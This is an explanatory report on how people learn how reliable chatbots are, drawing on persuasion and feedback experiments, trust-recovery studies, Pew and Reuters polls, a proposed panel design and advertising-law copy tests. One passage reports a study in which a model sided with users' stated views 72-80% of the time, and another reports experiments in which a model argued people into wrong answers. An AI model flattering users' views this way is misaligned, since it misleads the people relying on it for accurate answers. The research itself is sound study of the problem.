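Across all five conversations of the fourth experiment, GPT-5 got people to agree 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. A good record also helped GPT-5 much more than it helped human advisers.

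This doesn't mean that people trust machines more than humans. Nobody told participants which kind of adviser they had, and 53% of those talking to a person guessed that it was an AI. A physics teacher would also have been a fairer comparison for GPT-5 than the human advisers, who were ordinary participants fresh from the same quiz. These advisers had to argue against their own original answer 48% of the time, and their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. When they defended a right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

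The advisers' explanations may also account for the weak effect of a human adviser's good record. Participants thought the helpful human and AI advisers had been wrong about equally often, but they rated only the AI as more reliable as a result. It is reasonable to give less weight to a right answer when the adviser's explanation for it is nonsense.

### When belief and reliance learn different things

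Jones and colleagues also asked participants afterward how often the adviser had said something incorrect, on a scale of 1 to 7. With feedback, the average was 3.0 for the always-right model, 4.6 for the half-right one and 5.6 for the always-wrong one. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, the averages were 3.0, 4.0 and 4.0. People there had some idea that the less accurate models made more errors, yet they followed all three about equally.

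In the third experiment, people who got no feedback rated the always-wrong model as more deceptive than the helpful one, but their estimates of how often each made errors didn't reliably differ. Yet they had resisted many of the always-wrong model's claims. During the first four conversations, when the model disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time when its answer was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. They seem to have treated each disagreement as unsettled rather than as evidence about the model.

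Telling people how accurate an AI has been can change their beliefs without changing their behavior. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, participants who were told the AI's accuracy rates later estimated them more accurately, although they still understated the differences between the rates. Their use of its recommendations hardly changed. A company that published its error rates might therefore improve its users' survey answers without improving their decisions.

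Jones and colleagues' design also removed a clue that many users have. Participants had been wrong on half of the questions they discussed, and the adviser agreed with them exactly half the time, so they couldn't use agreement to judge its accuracy. An accountant who is right about 80% of yes-or-no tax questions would have this clue. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to hers, would agree with her 74% of the time, while one that is right half the time would agree 50% of the time. She could tell the two chatbots apart after enough questions without looking up any answers.

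This works only if the chatbot doesn't adjust its answers to suit the accountant. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions chose the answer that matched a user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, where a neutral model would average 50%. If the accountant states her view before asking, agreement is a much poorer guide.

Naveed and Fain also tested a version of the chatbot instructed to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, this version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for one instructed to agree. But when 200 people discussed policy questions with the versions, they trusted the accuracy-first version less than the ordinary one (3.73 against 4.26 out of 5). They did not trust the most agreeable version significantly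 less than the ordinary one.

The participants discussed questions with no single correct answer, such as whether to adopt a four-day workweek, and never saw the separate tests that measured the model's accuracy, so they weren't choosing falsehood over truth. The instructions may also have changed the model's tone. Still, trust ratings can favor a less accurate chatbot when people can't find out which answers are right, and a company that trains its chatbot on such ratings could make it less accurate.

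### First impressions and recovery

If one error lowers belief more than one right answer raises it, an early mistake could keep belief low for a long time. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error on the third. Trust fell immediately, then recovered far more slowly than people's ratings of the individual answers. Each participant also got one of three aids meant to repair trust: confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or a chance to give it feedback. Trust recovered similarly with all three.

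The researchers warn that early errors may damage trust permanently. However, trust was recovering, quickly at first and then more slowly, as it would if people simply kept count of how often the model was right. It had been right 67% of the time after three questions, 90% after ten and 95% after 20. The study also can't show that a later error would have hurt trust less, because everyone saw the error on the third question.

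Experiments that varied when errors occurred appear to disagree. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, asked 208 people to evaluate 14 legal cases with advice from an algorithm. Trust fell after both early and late errors and recovered quickly from both, but people's reliance on the advice was significantly lower only after an early error.

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) found that late errors lowered trust more than early ones. They showed 364 people 14 images that an AI had classified, with at most one false alarm. Trust was lowest when a serious error came last (2.72 out of 5), compared with 3.35 when a minor error came last. The differences were clear only among people imagining a military job, not among those imagining social media moderation.

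The timing of the survey may explain the disagreement. Freel and colleagues asked about trust once, after the last image, so people who had just seen an error had no chance to regain trust. Kahr and colleagues followed people through the cases after an error. A late error can produce the lowest rating even if it doesn't do the most lasting harm to trust, and a pollster who calls a user right after a bad answer will get a low rating for the same reason.

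People also have to recognize an error before it can affect their first impression. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) found that first impressions of an intelligent system mattered only for people who knew the subject. Those who saw it fail first began with low trust, which stayed fairly low even as the system improved. People who didn't know the subject couldn't tell whether the system had started well or badly. So the users a chatbot could most easily mislead are the least likely to lose trust in it because of early mistakes.

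People can also overreact to individual errors. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), participants made predictions with help from an AI that was, on average, more accurate than they were. When following the AI made a prediction worse, participants who saw the outcome trusted it less on the next prediction and did worse on that one too. They would have done better to treat the bad result as one of the errors that even a good adviser makes.

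How a person explains an error affects what she expects next. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) sorted people's comments about different chatbot mistakes. About 18% of comments on hallucinations, where the chatbot made something up, expressed a loss of trust, compared with 9% of comments on ordinary factual errors. Comments on hallucinations were also more likely to make future trust depend on how the chatbot performed (20% against 12%). This may be because an outdated fact suggests a gap in one subject, while a chatbot could make something up on any subject.

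A good explanation of an error can increase trust in a chatbot. One of Sen and Lee's participants reported losing no trust in Drew, the chatbot that corrected its own false health claim, because the correction "reinforced" it. But Sen and Lee also cite research on robots in which apologies, explanations and promises did not fully restore trust after repeated failures, while evidence that the robot had improved raised trust above its starting level.

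### Feedback in daily use

The laboratory results probably show the best that people can do. Li and Steyvers gave feedback immediately after every answer, and their AI's confidence was so informative that someone who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of its answers correctly. Real models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones much less well, with a typical AUC of about 0.71 according to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. If half of the answers were right and the confidence scores roughly followed bell curves, someone who knew the pattern would judge only about 65% correctly. Most chatbots don't display a confidence figure, so users would have to learn from tone.

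Real chatbots are also neither always right nor always wrong. Four answers are enough to tell those two extremes apart in Jones and colleagues' experiments. But a chatbot that is right 95% of the time will get four in a row right 81% of the time, and one that is right 85% of the time will do so 52% of the time. If a user starts out thinking she is equally likely to have either one, four right answers should make her only 61% sure that she has the better one, even though the worse one makes three times as many errors.

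People find out quickly whether some chatbot answers were right, but for others they find out late or never. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), a field study with eight people, participants revised their trust after they ran a chatbot's code, cooked its recipe or checked its answer somewhere else. One person found a travel itinerary useful for narrowing down options but less dependable for hotel prices. That lesson is more useful than a general change in trust, and the participant could learn it because the prices were easy to check. Someone who takes a chatbot's career advice may wait years for a result, which will also depend on luck and the job market.

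Partial feedback can make people overestimate or underestimate a chatbot's reliability. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right, and a user finds out about only 5 of the 20 errors because the others never cause visible trouble. If she assumes all the other answers were right, she will believe it is right 95% of the time. Another user checks only the 20 answers that look doubtful and finds that 10 are wrong. If he takes those as typical, he will believe it is right 50% of the time. Both would get a better estimate by checking a random sample of answers.

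*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, describes people developing a sense of when to trust a chatbot through repeated use, guided partly by intuition. People who rely on intuition will sometimes have their suspicions confirmed, but they won't find out about errors they never suspected, and they may not see this as a problem.

What people do after an error is also weak evidence of what they have learned. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found in chat logs that students who ran into more wrong or inconsistent answers kept using ChatGPT for longer, and one carried on through 141 turns of errors. The study suggests that breakdowns could deepen students' involvement, but it is at least as likely that students ran into more errors because they used ChatGPT for longer. A student debugging code can also lower her estimate of ChatGPT's accuracy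 and keep using it, since each attempt takes little effort and she can run the code to see whether it works.

Finally, people learn how reliable a chatbot is more slowly through daily use than the models change. Someone who checks two answers a day needs 25 days to collect the 50 results that Li and Steyvers' participants got in about nine minutes. By then OpenAI may have replaced the model, as it did with GPT-6 Sol after a week.

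## What polls and long-running studies show about trust over time

Participants in the feedback experiments learned about one AI within minutes, while polls include people who have used chatbots for years and people who have never tried one. Most polls are repeated cross-sections, in which the pollster asks a new sample the same question each time and compares the totals. Panel studies, which question the same people several times, cost more and are much rarer. The published results are mostly about trust, and none of the poll figures below is an estimate of how many chatbot answers in 100 are right.

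### What the recurring polls ask

The Pew Research Center surveyed US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). It surveyed them again in August for two short reports, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) and *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026). Plainspoke (2026), a news digest, summarized the August results.

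The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at the University of Oxford, publishes two series of reports. The first is the annual *Digital News Report* (Reuters Institute, 2026), which includes a chapter on chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026). The second began in 2024 and includes *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) and *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Reuters Institute, 2026). Simon described the latest results in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026). The survey's dates and methods are in fg-zettelkasten (2026), an online collection of research notes.

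| Poll | Dates and sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | Feb. 17–23, 2026; 2,502 US adults who don't use chatbots | Whether "I don't trust them to give accurate information" is a reason | Major reason 45%, minor 30%, not a reason 23% |
| Pew, August | Aug. 24–30, 2026; those of 5,166 US adults who ever get news from chatbots | How often they see information they think is inaccurate | At least sometimes, 57% |
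| Pew, August | Same survey; those who have seen AI search summaries | Trust in the summaries | At least some, 58% |
| Reuters generative AI report, 2025 | June 5–July 15, 2025; those of about 2,000 people in each of six countries who have seen AI search answers | Trust in the answers | 50% |
| Reuters *Digital News Report* | Published June 2026; almost 100,000 people in 48 markets | Trust in news from chatbots | 20% (users 44%, non-users 17%) |
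| Reuters generative AI report, 2026 | Aug. 14–Sept. 28, 2026; those of about 2,000 people in each of nine countries who use AI for factual questions | Trust in the answers | 75% |

Only the first two rows are about accuracy. In the others, each respondent decides what it means to trust an answer.

Readers could easily mistake the 57% in the second row for an error rate. The people it describes make up 35% of adults, and most of them get news from chatbots only rarely. Suppose one of them uses a chatbot that gets 5% of news questions wrong, and she notices every error. If she asks ten questions in a year, she has a 40% chance of seeing at least one error. If she asks 100, she should see about five. If the company then halves the error rate and she triples her use to 300 questions, she should see seven or eight. She may well change her answer from "rarely" to "sometimes" even though the chatbot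 has become more accurate.

People can also report only the errors they notice, and they may count correct answers they disbelieve as errors, so the 57% should not be compared directly with an audit of the answers themselves. Pew Research Center's *Study AI assistants often misrepresent news content* cites an analysis that found at least one significant problem in 45% of 3,000 AI replies to news questions. Because that is a share of replies and Pew's 57% is a share of people, subtracting one from the other would not show whether the public is too pessimistic.

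The year before, about half of chatbot news users said they at least sometimes saw inaccurate information. New users could account for some of the increase to 57%, because the share of adults who ever get news from chatbots rose from 25% to 35%. But if the earlier users had stayed and half of them still reported errors, about 75% of the newcomers would have had to report errors too. Such a large difference between the groups is possible, but it is more likely that some earlier users also began to report more errors, perhaps because they asked more questions.

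Pew also asked how easy it was to tell what was true. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who found it easy rose from 24% to 29%, the share who found it difficult rose from about 33% to 36%, and the share who weren't sure fell from 42% to 34%. A journalist could accurately report either increase on its own. Neither answer shows how reliable people think chatbots are, since someone may find it easy because the chatbot is nearly always right or because its mistakes are obvious.

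In February, Pew asked people who don't use chatbots why they don't. Forty-five percent of them, or about 23% of all adults, called distrust of accuracy a major reason. But people could give several major reasons, and 60% said they weren't interested and 54% were concerned about their personal information. Many of these people might stay away even if chatbots were perfectly accurate. Some users may have equally low opinions of chatbots' accuracy, but Pew didn't ask them this question.

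When asked whether chatbots help or hurt how informed they are, 58% of users said they help and 10% said they hurt. Users who gave the same answer could still hold very different beliefs about accuracy, since someone can learn a lot from a source she expects to be wrong one time in five.

### Trust in what?

Two Reuters Institute surveys from 2026 give very different figures for trust among users. In the *Digital News Report*, 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots. Simon reports that in the generative AI survey, 72% of people who used AI for news trusted the answers.

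Part of the gap may come from the choice of countries, since one survey covered 48 markets and the other covered nine, most of them rich. The surveys also asked about trust in different things. A person judging "news from AI chatbots" may think of everything a chatbot could tell anyone about the news, and of stories about invented quotations. When she judges the answers she got, she can think of the questions she chose to ask, and she may have chosen them well. A company could cite the 72% as proof that its users trust it, even though a critic could use the 44% to argue that most don't.

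The share of the public who trust a chatbot brand can also rise because more people have heard of it, even if those who already knew it don't change their opinion. In the 2025 survey, 29% of people across six countries trusted ChatGPT, compared with 18% for Google's Gemini and 12% each for Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI. Most other brands had single-digit scores, which Simon and colleagues attribute mainly to low awareness.

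Rising use of AI is also poor evidence of rising belief in its accuracy. When people gave their reasons for using AI, 64% chose faster and easier answers and 56% chose interacting in ordinary language. Only 21% said they got more reliable information from AI than from other sources. Some of the other 79% may think AI is just as reliable as those sources, but speed seems to be a much bigger attraction than accuracy, as it was for the graduate students who turned to AI late at night.

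Whether trust is rising or falling depends on what people are judging. Plainspoke reports that 58% of Americans who had seen AI search summaries trusted them at least some, up from 53% a year earlier. Over roughly the same period, the polling company Morning Consult found that Americans were "souring on AI" while finding more uses for it. According to its *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), the AI industry is now among the least trusted industries the company tracks, although trust is stable or rising in most countries outside the English-speaking developed world. In Japan, for example, ChatGPT and Gemini each increased their share of users by 15.5 points in a year, and trust rose with use.

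The two American trends are compatible because a person can think better of the summaries at the top of her search results and worse of the industry that makes them. Confidence in companies may also stay the same while use grows. In both August 2024 and February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Researchers cannot tell from any of these trends whether people raised or lowered their estimates of accuracy.

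A poll that asked what chatbots can do wouldn't fill this gap, because it wouldn't measure how often people think chatbots succeed. Two people might agree that a chatbot can prepare a tax return but disagree about whether it gets 70% or 95% of returns right.

### When the question changes

The rise in American chatbot use from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026 is based on answers to two different questions. In 2024 Pew asked, "Have you ever used an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?" It asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots, and counted the other 28% of adults as not having used one. In 2026 the question began "Do you ever use" and went to everyone.

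The two changes probably work in opposite directions. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up should have said yes in 2024 and no in 2026, which makes the increase look too small. But some of the 28% may have used a chatbot inside another app without recognizing the word. If a tenth of that 28% would have said yes on seeing the brand names, the 2024 figure would have been about 36%, and the increase 13 points instead of 16. Use clearly grew a lot, but the exact amount is uncertain.

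A change like this can distort a trend in trust even more, because it determines who counts as a user. For example, if 60 of 100 people who have ever used a chatbot trust it, asking "have you ever used" gives a trust rate among users of 60%. If 20 of the 100 tried it once and left, and only four of those 20 trust it, asking "do you ever use" excludes them, and the rate among the remaining 80 is 56/80, or 70%. The change in wording alone raises the rate by ten points.

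Pew's questions about news show how large wording effects can be. In February, it asked chatbot users whether they ever used chatbots "to get news", and 13% of all adults said yes. In August, it asked how often people got news from chatbots, and 35% said they did at least rarely, including 20% who chose "rarely" and 15% who chose "often" or "sometimes". Use can't have nearly tripled in six months, because the figure for the August question was already 25% a year earlier. People who occasionally get news from a chatbot seem to answer "no" when "rarely" isn't an option.

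According to Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, the earlier wave surveyed 5,153 adults from August 18 to 24, 2025. The two August surveys were a year apart and used the same answer options, so they allow a comparison that the February survey doesn't.

Even when a pollster uses the same method each time, the thing being measured can change. The share of Americans who often see AI summaries in search results rose from 45% to 59% in a year. Eddy points out that the summaries may have become more common, people may have noticed them more, or both. Someone who has only just learned to recognize AI summaries may have been trusting them for months.

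### When the users change

The *Digital News Report* figures make it easy to see how a growing number of users can move a total. If u is the share of people who use chatbots for news, overall trust is

$$T = u\,T_{\text{users}} + (1-u)\,T_{\text{non-users}}$$

If u, the group's share of the sample, is 10%, the overall rate is 0.10 × 44 + 0.90 × 17 = 19.7%, which rounds to the published 20%. The group the chapter calls "AI chatbot users" is probably the people who use chatbots for news, rather than everyone who uses a chatbot for any purpose, because the published rates fit only if the group is about 11% of the sample (rounding allows roughly 7% to 15%), and weekly news use was 10%.

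Now suppose that share doubles. The first row below uses the published rates, and the other rows are invented:

| | Users | Trust among users | Trust among non-users | Overall trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 44% | 17% | 19.7% |
| Both rates stay the same | 20% | 44% | 17% | 22.4% |
| Both rates fall | 20% | 42% | 16% | 21.2% |
| Nobody changes their mind | 20% | 37% | 15.4% | 19.7% |

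In the second row, overall trust rises by 2.7 points although neither group's rate has changed. Simon and colleagues usually treat differences of up to two points in their own surveys as meaningless, so growth in users alone could produce a change big enough to report. In the third row, overall trust rises even though both rates have fallen.

The last row is the hardest to guess from published totals. In a group of 1,000 people, 100 use chatbots. Of these users, 44% trust chatbots, compared with 17% of the non-users. Another 100 people then start using chatbots, 30 of whom already trusted them. Because this 30% rate is lower than the rate among existing users, trust among users falls to 37% (74 of 200). Because it is higher than the rate among non-users, trust among the remaining non-users also falls, to 15.4%. A newspaper could report that trust had fallen in both groups even though nobody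 had changed their mind.

The second row has the opposite problem, because people can change their minds while both rates stay constant. If these are the same 1,000 people, the number who trust chatbots rose from 197 to 224, so at least 27 of them changed their minds. They may have come to trust chatbots by using them, or begun to trust them for some other reason and then started using them. A repeated cross-section can't distinguish these explanations, even if it reports users and non-users separately, because people move between the groups.

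### Does using a chatbot raise trust?

A gap of 44% to 17% tempts people to conclude that experience wins users over. With 10% users, the published rates produce these numbers for every 1,000 people:

| | Use chatbots for news | Don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust news from chatbots | 44 | 153 | 197 |
| Don't express trust | 56 | 747 | 803 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Users are about two and a half times as likely as non-users to trust chatbots (comparing down the columns), and people who trust chatbots are about three times as likely to use them as those who don't (22% against 7%, comparing along the rows). Both comparisons come from the same four numbers, which are consistent with use creating trust, but also with only people who already trust chatbots choosing to use them.

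The Reuters Institute leans toward the second explanation, that trust affects whether people use chatbots for news. Pew's findings give this some support, since nearly half of non-users named distrust of accuracy as a major reason for not using them. People who try a chatbot and dislike the answers may also stop using it. Even if using a chatbot lowered everyone's trust a little, those who lost the most trust could quit, leaving users who were still more trusting than the public.

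Users differ from non-users in other ways that could affect trust. Among the youngest adults, 17% use chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest. Among people extremely interested in news, 19% do, compared with 7% of those not very interested. Researchers can compare people of the same age and interest in news, but they can't be sure they have measured every difference that affects trust. Non-users are also judging something they haven't tried, and many may not have an opinion. The 83% who don't express trust can include people who answered neutrally, so not all of them are necessarily distrustful.

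The Reuters Institute found that countries with more trust in chatbot news also had more use, and that the relationship was much tighter than for social media. This doesn't show whether trust led to use or use led to trust, either. People in some countries may also have been more willing to say yes to a pollster about both.

Some evidence suggests that people who know more about AI trust it slightly less. According to the summary in fg-zettelkasten, the 2026 generative AI survey tested people's knowledge with 52 true-or-false items. People who knew more about AI were more aware of AI systems, but among equally aware people, those who knew more used and trusted the systems slightly less, apparently because they knew more about the technology's limitations. The Edinburgh students who said they understood language models also trusted ChatGPT a little less. Both results are correlations, and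 knowing about chatbots isn't the same as using them. To measure the effect of use, researchers have to change how much people use chatbots and see what happens to their beliefs.

### Studies that follow people, or their words

*A longitudinal study on artificial intelligence adoption* (2024) reports a panel survey from ChatGPT's first year. Students in the Netherlands who had used ChatGPT in their studies answered questions twice, eight months apart. Use of ChatGPT fell significantly among the 222 students in the final analysis. Changes in trust predicted changes in use, as did changes in how creepy students found ChatGPT and how much control they felt they had over using it.

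This is better evidence than a single comparison of users with non-users, because stable differences between students can't explain a change within a student, but it doesn't show that lost trust made students stop. A student who gave up ChatGPT because her university restricted it might come to think less of it afterward. The two surveys were also eight months apart, so they fell in different parts of the academic year, when students may have different amounts of writing to do.

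The study included only students who had already used ChatGPT, so some could stop using it but none could start. Use could therefore fall in this group while rising among students overall. Of the 355 students who qualified, 133 were missing from the final analysis, 22 of them because they were no longer students. Those who had lost interest in ChatGPT may have been less likely to answer another survey about it, in which case the real decline was larger. The study measured trust on a rating scale, so it doesn't show how accurate students thought ChatGPT was.

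*Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots* (Landerberg, Flatmo and Said, 2026) followed 27 people who used My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat, for four weeks. Their written answers suggest that trust changed as they adjusted their expectations, improved their prompts and decided when to rely on the chatbot. Perceived ability influenced trust, as did privacy, the chatbot's humanlike manner and trust in Snapchat itself. Perceived ability is close to a belief about reliability, but the study was qualitative and didn't produce a rate to compare with My AI's record.

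If a user learns to ask clearer questions, a larger share of the answers she gets will be right, even from an unchanged model, so her estimate of its reliability ought to rise. A researcher who tests the model only on a fixed list of well-written questions would miss this improvement and might wrongly conclude that she had become overconfident.

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two surveys of about 1,500 people each in Switzerland, one before ChatGPT's launch and one after. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and more people wanted humans alone to make decisions. The questions measured acceptance of AI in decisions that affect people, and someone could believe an AI was more accurate than a human official and still object to letting it decide. With only two dates, the study also can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that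 of other changes in that period.

Researchers can avoid the problem of survey questions that change over time by studying what people write unprompted. Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?* describes an analysis of more than 230,000 posts from 39 AI-related forums on Reddit, from November 2022 to June 2025. A computer model classified 31% of the posts as expressing trust, 26% as expressing distrust, 41% as neither and 1% as both. Trust was somewhat more common than distrust throughout the period. It rose slightly around several product releases in 2023, while distrust increased around an OpenAI developer event late that year.

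In the posts, personal experience was the most common reason for both trust and distrust, and people wrote more about whether the technology worked than about ethics. So the posts contain beliefs about accuracy, but the categories combine reliability with competence and integrity, and they don't record how often anyone expected a right answer.

The analysis also counts posts rather than people. Suppose someone gets 95 right answers and five wrong ones, and posts about only two of the wrong ones because right answers don't seem worth posting about. The analysis would record two expressions of distrust from a person who thinks the chatbot is right 95% of the time. A product release can bring new people to a forum, or give existing members something to praise, without making anyone more trusting. The researchers warn that Reddit may not represent other platforms or the wider public, and the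 data end before the 2026 model releases.

### A panel that could separate the causes

Suppose a panel finds that people's estimate of a chatbot's accuracy on tax questions has risen from 70 right answers in 100 to 76 over six months. They may have learned from using it. The company may have improved the model, or the people with low estimates may have stopped answering the survey. Favorable news coverage could also have raised everyone's estimate. No existing study seems able to tell these apart, but one study could, if it combined several designs:

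1. Recruit a random sample of adults who use chatbots little or not at all, and ask each for the number of right answers they expect in 100 on several kinds of question. Show them examples of each kind, so that everyone judges the same thing.
2. Randomly give a third of them nothing, a third an account with a model that stays the same for six months, and a third an account whose model the company updates as usual. Don't tell the last two groups which version they have.
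3. Repeat the questions every two months, and spread the interviews evenly over the weeks in between.
4. Each time, test both models on the same questions, and also check a sample of the answers that participants actually received.
5. Each time, put the questions to a fresh sample that has never taken part.

The accounts separate three of the causes. Here are invented results for the average change in expected right answers:

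| Group | Change after six months | Difference from the row above | Likely cause of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No account | +2 | | News coverage and other outside events |
| Unchanged model | +5 | +3 | Use of the chatbot |
| Updated model | +9 | +4 | Improvement in the model |

If the updated model's accuracy on the same questions had risen from 80% to 88%, a four-point difference in belief would mean that people had noticed about half of the improvement. That would fit the laboratory finding that people who report a percentage tend to adjust it about half as far as they should.

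The researcher can correct for the fact that some people in the first group will use chatbots anyway and some with accounts will ignore their accounts. Suppose accounts with the unchanged model raise the share who use a chatbot weekly from 30% to 60%, and raise the average estimate by three points. The effect on the people who took up weekly use because of the account is then 3/0.30, or ten points. This assumes that the account affects beliefs only through use. A free gift might also create goodwill, which is more likely to distort a trust rating than an estimate of tax answers.

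To measure the effect of news coverage, the researcher needs both the staggered interviews and the group without accounts. If a chatbot's false legal citations make headlines on a Tuesday, she can compare people interviewed the week before with those interviewed the week after. Because she assigned the interview dates at random, the two sets should otherwise be alike. A sudden drop in trust across all three groups would point to the story, but she should also check each group separately because coverage might affect users differently from non-users.

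When people drop out of a study, average trust can change even if nobody's beliefs do. Suppose 60 of every 100 participants expect 80 right answers and the other 40 expect 60, for an average of 72. If half of the doubters leave, the average rises to 75. The researcher can catch this by comparing the remaining participants' average with what the same people said at the beginning, which was also 75. She can't see how the beliefs of those who left changed afterward, but she can pay some of them well for a short final interview.

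The fresh samples can also show when repeated questioning has changed participants. Someone who must estimate a chatbot's accuracy every two months may start to notice its errors. If returning participants give lower estimates than new respondents with similar experience, and dropout doesn't explain the difference, the survey has probably changed the beliefs it was meant to measure.

Such a study would need about 390 people in each group at the end to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference between two groups, if individual changes vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. If people dropped out at the same rate as in the Dutch study, it would have to start with about 630 in each group, or nearly 1,900 in all, not counting the fresh samples. The researcher would also need either a company to keep an old model running for six months or a model whose weights are public.

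A cheaper way to start would be to add one question to Pew's standing American Trends Panel, asking how many of a chatbot's answers in 100 are right. Pew could link each person's answers whenever it surveyed the same people again, which would show whether people who start using chatbots already had higher estimates. Without random assignment, it couldn't establish what caused a later change. Selection into the panel is also a problem. 12% of households responded to the recruitment surveys, and after refusals and departures the cumulative response rate in February 2026 was 3%. Weighting can correct for age or education, but people who agree to answer online surveys for years may also be more comfortable with chatbots than people of the same age who refused.

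## How advertising law proves what a message implies

A judge in an advertising case has to isolate what one message led people to believe, whereas a poll records their beliefs whatever the cause. US regulators and courts have worked out ways to do this in disputes over products such as cheese slices and plastic bags. If they can't tell what an advertisement implies by looking at it, they turn to outside evidence, ideally a copy test, which is a survey where people see the advertisement and say what it communicates.

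### What makes an advertisement deceptive

The FTC (1983) explained its approach in a letter to Congress known as the Deception Statement. To show that an advertisement is deceptive, the FTC must establish three things:

1. The seller made a claim, left something out or did something else that is likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what those consumers choose or do.

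The FTC can find an advertisement deceptive without showing that it fooled anyone. It doesn't hold sellers responsible for every misreading, so a bakery can sell American-made "Danish pastry" even if a few people think it comes from Denmark. But a reading can be reasonable without being the most common one, and if an advertisement has two reasonable meanings, the seller is liable for the false one. Misleading a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers is enough, though the FTC didn't specify a percentage.

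What counts as reasonable depends on the audience. The FTC judges a prescription-drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. When an advertisement offers a supposed cure to terminally ill people, the FTC judges it by its effect on them, since they may be especially ready to believe it.

Sellers can also deceive by staying silent. Someone who pays close to list price for a recent used car will probably assume that nobody has used it in a way that lowers its value, so a dealer who knows otherwise has to tell them. The FTC sometimes presumes that buyers make such assumptions and sometimes demands evidence. It dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska because its own lawyers hadn't shown that buyers assumed the goods were handmade by Alaska Natives.

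### Claims the FTC can find without a survey

The words of an express claim establish its meaning. For implied claims, the FTC follows the order it used in its 1984 Thompson Medical decision, starting with the whole advertisement. If the commissioners can't say with confidence what it implies, they consider extrinsic evidence, which can include expert opinion and consumer testimony. They give the most weight to a survey of what people thought after reading that advertisement.

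Kraft challenged this approach in *Kraft, Inc., Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent* (1992), a Seventh Circuit case about its individually wrapped cheese slices. Between 1985 and 1987, Kraft advertised that each slice contained, or came from, five ounces of milk, and it linked the milk to the calcium that children need. But processing removed about 30% of the milk's calcium, and most imitation slices had roughly as much calcium as Kraft's.

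The FTC found two false implied claims: that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk, and that it had more calcium than imitation slices. The commissioners relied on their own reading of the advertisements and used the survey evidence only as a check. They found the second claim only in the advertisements that mentioned imitation slices. An FTC judge had also found it in another set, but the commissioners disagreed, partly because the outside evidence didn't support that reading.

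Kraft argued that the FTC should always need extrinsic evidence to find that an advertisement makes an implied claim. It said that five commissioners can't know what the public will infer, and that they have already read a complaint that describes what to look for. A company could test its advertisement on consumers, find no implied claim and still lose the case.

The federal appeals court in Chicago rejected this argument. It held that the FTC can rely on its own reading when a claim is "reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement". Implied claims range from obvious to barely discernible, and the FTC needs outside evidence only for those that aren't clear. The judges conceded that legal scholars had made a compelling case for using such evidence as a rule.

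Kraft makes a good point that reading the complaint can influence how a commissioner interprets an ad, just as a leading question can influence a survey respondent. The court answered that the FTC has experience with advertising, but experience doesn't remove that influence.

### Suits between competitors

A company can also sue a rival for false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal statute, but it usually has a heavier burden. *Implied Claims and Communication Surveys*, a chapter in a handbook for advertising lawyers, gives the example of an invented painkiller that works no differently at night. The chapter treats the phrase "formulated for nighttime use" as literally false and the name "Nighttime Painkiller X" as false by necessary implication. A judge can rule against either without evidence about consumers.

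"Try Painkiller X before bed" is different, because people can literally do that. A rival who objects has to show that a "not insubstantial number" of consumers take it to mean that the pill is made for nighttime use. Judges aren't supposed to decide this from their own reaction, so the rival typically needs a survey. The Seventh Circuit noted that some courts have found implied claims without one.

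The rival also has to prove that the implied claim is false, while the FTC can act against a claim if the seller had no reasonable basis for it. According to *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026), an article by the law firm Troutman, the rival must also show actual or likely injury to itself. The FTC could therefore win a case against an advertisement without any survey, while a competitor could lose a lawsuit over the same advertisement because its survey was poor.

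### How a copy test works

Suppose a company sells a water filter that doesn't remove lead. Its advertisement has the words "Clean water for your family" above a picture of a corroded pipe, and the FTC suspects that the picture implies protection from lead. A researcher could test this as follows:

1. **Choose whom to ask.** She recruits people who might buy a water filter. If the company aimed the advertisement at parents of young children, she recruits those parents.
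2. **Assign them at random to two versions.** Half see the real advertisement. The other half see a control version that is identical except that it has no pipe. Both groups see it at a readable size, much as they would in a magazine.
3. **Ask an open question first.** "What, if anything, did you learn about the filter from this advertisement?" doesn't mention lead, so anyone who brings up lead got the idea somewhere else.
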